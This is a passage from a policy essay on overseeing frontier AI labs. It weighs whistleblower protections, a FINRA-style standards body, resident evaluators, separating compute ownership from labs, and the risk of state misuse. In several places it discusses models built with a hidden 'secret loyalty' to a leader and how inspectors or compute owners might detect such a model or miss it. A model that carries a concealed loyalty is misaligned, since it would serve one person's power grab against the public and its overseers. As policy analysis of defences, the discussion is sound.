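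British law protects DeepMind's London staff by voiding any contract term that stops a worker from reporting a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal duty. DeepMind could not lawfully use its lifelong ban on disparaging the company to prevent such a report. But a researcher would have to be confident that a strange training run fell into one of those categories, and might need a lawyer to tell. A statute could remove this doubt by making it an offence to hide a loyalty in a model, and by protecting anyone who reported it, including contractors and data-centre staff.

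### Standards bodies and resident evaluators

Demis Hassabis's 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a different kind of regulator, a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The AI body would identify frontier labs by their models' scores on technical tests and update its evaluations as the models improved. At first, labs would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Later, the body could become stricter and even coordinate a slowdown.

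Such a body could recruit technical staff and change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law. But a review that begins 30 days before release comes after months of internal use. Aaron Scher, a researcher who favours halting work on superintelligence, objected that much of the risk comes from internal deployment. Other critics asked whether a lab could avoid review by never releasing a model. Google could do that more easily than most, because it can use a model in its own business without selling access to it.

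Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, warned that an AI version of FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers, could come to serve the companies it regulates. Those few companies would fund it, employ most of the experts it needed and might later hire its staff. He thinks it would also need an AI version of the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would apply before release, when only insiders have the model.

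Resident evaluators come closest to having the independent knowledge that an outside compute owner is supposed to have. They would see code and data that cloud companies promise not to read, and the chief executive could not dismiss them. American nuclear plants have had government inspectors on site since the late 1970s, and the regulator moves each inspector after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the operators.

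Banking offers a less encouraging example. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She sued, claiming her superiors did so because she refused to soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether she was right. But she had secretly recorded colleagues worrying about how to challenge the bank politely. Evaluators, like internal auditors, need superiors who want to hear bad news.

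David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, but he meant that a leading lab would gain from rules that weaker competitors could not afford. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A law that covered only frontier developers would reduce the problem, because few start-ups work at the frontier. The charge fits the Accord at least as well, given who drafted it. The risk of capture is also a reason to examine what a rule makes its sponsor give up. Amodei's proposal would let officials stop Anthropic's training runs, while the Accord lets each signatory choose its auditor.

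Neither proposal deals directly with a leader who misuses a model. Resident evaluators might notice the misuse, but only if the law required them to check who uses internal models and for what, as well as what the models can do.

### Separating compute from the lab by law

All the measures so far leave one controller in charge of both the lab and its machines. Structural separation would forbid that. It is the strongest remedy available because it would give the machines an outside owner.

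Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, describes the history of this remedy in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). American law has repeatedly barred firms that run essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. A 1906 law stopped railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railroads that owned coal mines could deny wagons to rival mines. Later rules kept banks out of ordinary commerce and limited television networks' ownership of programmes. Khan argues that a ban is often easier to enforce than a duty to treat everyone fairly, since a regulator can see who owns a company more easily than it can judge thousands of daily decisions. She also sees separation as a way to prevent excessive private power, a purpose that goes beyond prices.

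Google would be the easier company to split. One successor could own the data centres, the TPUs and the cloud business, and the other could own DeepMind and the consumer services. The compute company would start with many customers. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepMind would use just under half of the working chips, so the compute company could survive a dispute with it. If the law also barred the compute company from training frontier models, neither firm could run an AI workforce alone.

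Ownership needs as much care as the division of assets. In an ordinary spin-off, shareholders receive shares in the new company in proportion to their existing holdings, so Larry Page and Sergey Brin would have a majority of the votes in both firms. Railroads found a similar gap in 1909, when the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could carry coal mined by another company even if it owned that company's shares. Later courts had to narrow the exception. Giving every share in Google's compute company one vote would reduce Page and Brin's portion of the votes to under 12%. The same rule would leave Musk with about 42% of a company that owned Colossus, probably enough to control it, so SpaceX would need a ban on holding large stakes in both businesses.

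Meta would be harder to split, because its chips have few outside users. A new company that owned them would at first get nearly all its revenue from Meta, so it could hardly refuse Meta anything. It would become a useful check only after it had found other customers.

A separated lab could also buy new chips and become an integrated developer again. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how much compute any frontier developer may own, which would disrupt both Google's and Anthropic's plans for their own data centres.

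Opponents have several good arguments. Google designs its chips and models together, and engineers who now share plans freely would have to work through contracts. DeepMind would also have to pay the chips' owner a profit. At Epoch AI's price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, using its 1.58 million H100e for a year would cost DeepMind about $18.5 billion. If a quarter of that were profit, DeepMind would pay about $4.6 billion more than the chips cost to supply. Most of that money would move from one set of shareholders to another instead of being lost, but the added expense could still make the lab train less.

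Separation through the courts is also slow. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company did not break up until 1984. Judges have recently been reluctant to order breakups. In September 2025 one refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and two months later another rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Both cases were about consumer markets, so separating an AI lab from its computing power would probably need a new statute. Statutes can work faster. A 1933 law gave American banks a year to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities, although in 1999 Congress again let one corporate group own both kinds of business.

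Rivalry with China is the objection to separation most likely to persuade politicians. Alibaba and ByteDance would remain integrated while Google spent years splitting itself up. The delay could be harmful, but the separation itself may not be, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are also short of compute.

The case for separation depends on what the new compute company would do. It could refuse to serve the lab, and it would have few reasons of its own to help the lab's leader seize power. But it still would not see the lab's code or data, so it could easily miss a secret loyalty. A law that separated the firms would also need to require the compute company to report suspicious use and ensure that its contract allowed it to act. Otherwise the public would bear the cost of a break-up, and the new company would rent out computing power without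 questioning how it was used.

### The danger from the state

Officials could misuse any power that lets them inspect or stop a lab. A president with early access to a frontier model might use it against opponents, and one who could suspend a developer's licence might threaten to do so unless the developer supplied a secretly loyal version. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 concerned contracts, which the company could survive losing, but if licences were required, it could not operate without one.

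The existing rules offer little protection against this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude lawful federal activity from what they count as catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. Trump's AI task force, which oversees the Accord, has close ties to likely government users. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman lead it. One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, was a senior Pentagon official during the dispute with Anthropic. The task force had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) suggests that it will favour light rules. It has no known power to take a company's model, but a future law could give it that power.

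Dividing the power among several bodies reduces the danger if it is divided in the right way. Suppose three bodies vote independently on whether to stop a training run. Using invented numbers, each has a 70% chance of voting to stop a dangerous run and a 10% chance of voting to stop a harmless one because a politician wants to punish the lab.

| Who can stop a run | Dangerous run stopped | Harmless run stopped |
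|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 97% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 78% | 3% |
| All three together | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three to agree catches more of the dangerous runs than a single body would, and is harder for a vindictive politician to abuse. Letting each act alone catches even more of those runs but gives the politician three chances. If all three answer to the same president, they may vote together and do no better than one body's 70% and 10%.

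A federal commission may not be independent even if its members come from both parties. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC. Federal agencies, courts, state regulators and the European Commission answer to different people, so it is harder for anyone to control them all. California and New York each already have a regulator for developers that the president cannot dismiss, which is a reason to worry about federal efforts to override their laws. Forethought suggests giving legislators from all the major parties details of how developers use their systems, which would add another group with different interests.

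On this measure, Hassabis's standards body does worst if it alone decides what is safe. How well Amodei's law does depends on whether the officials who block training runs also employ the evaluators and whether a lab can quickly appeal to a court. Structural separation has an advantage over both because it creates a second private company that can refuse to serve a lab, without giving officials access to a model.

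Inspectors can also do their work with less access to the model than an ordinary user has. They could run agreed tests on the company's own machines, with no right to copy the weights, and the company, a court and a legislative committee could all read a log of every question the inspectors asked. An official who wanted the model for an intelligence agency would then have to ask for it openly.
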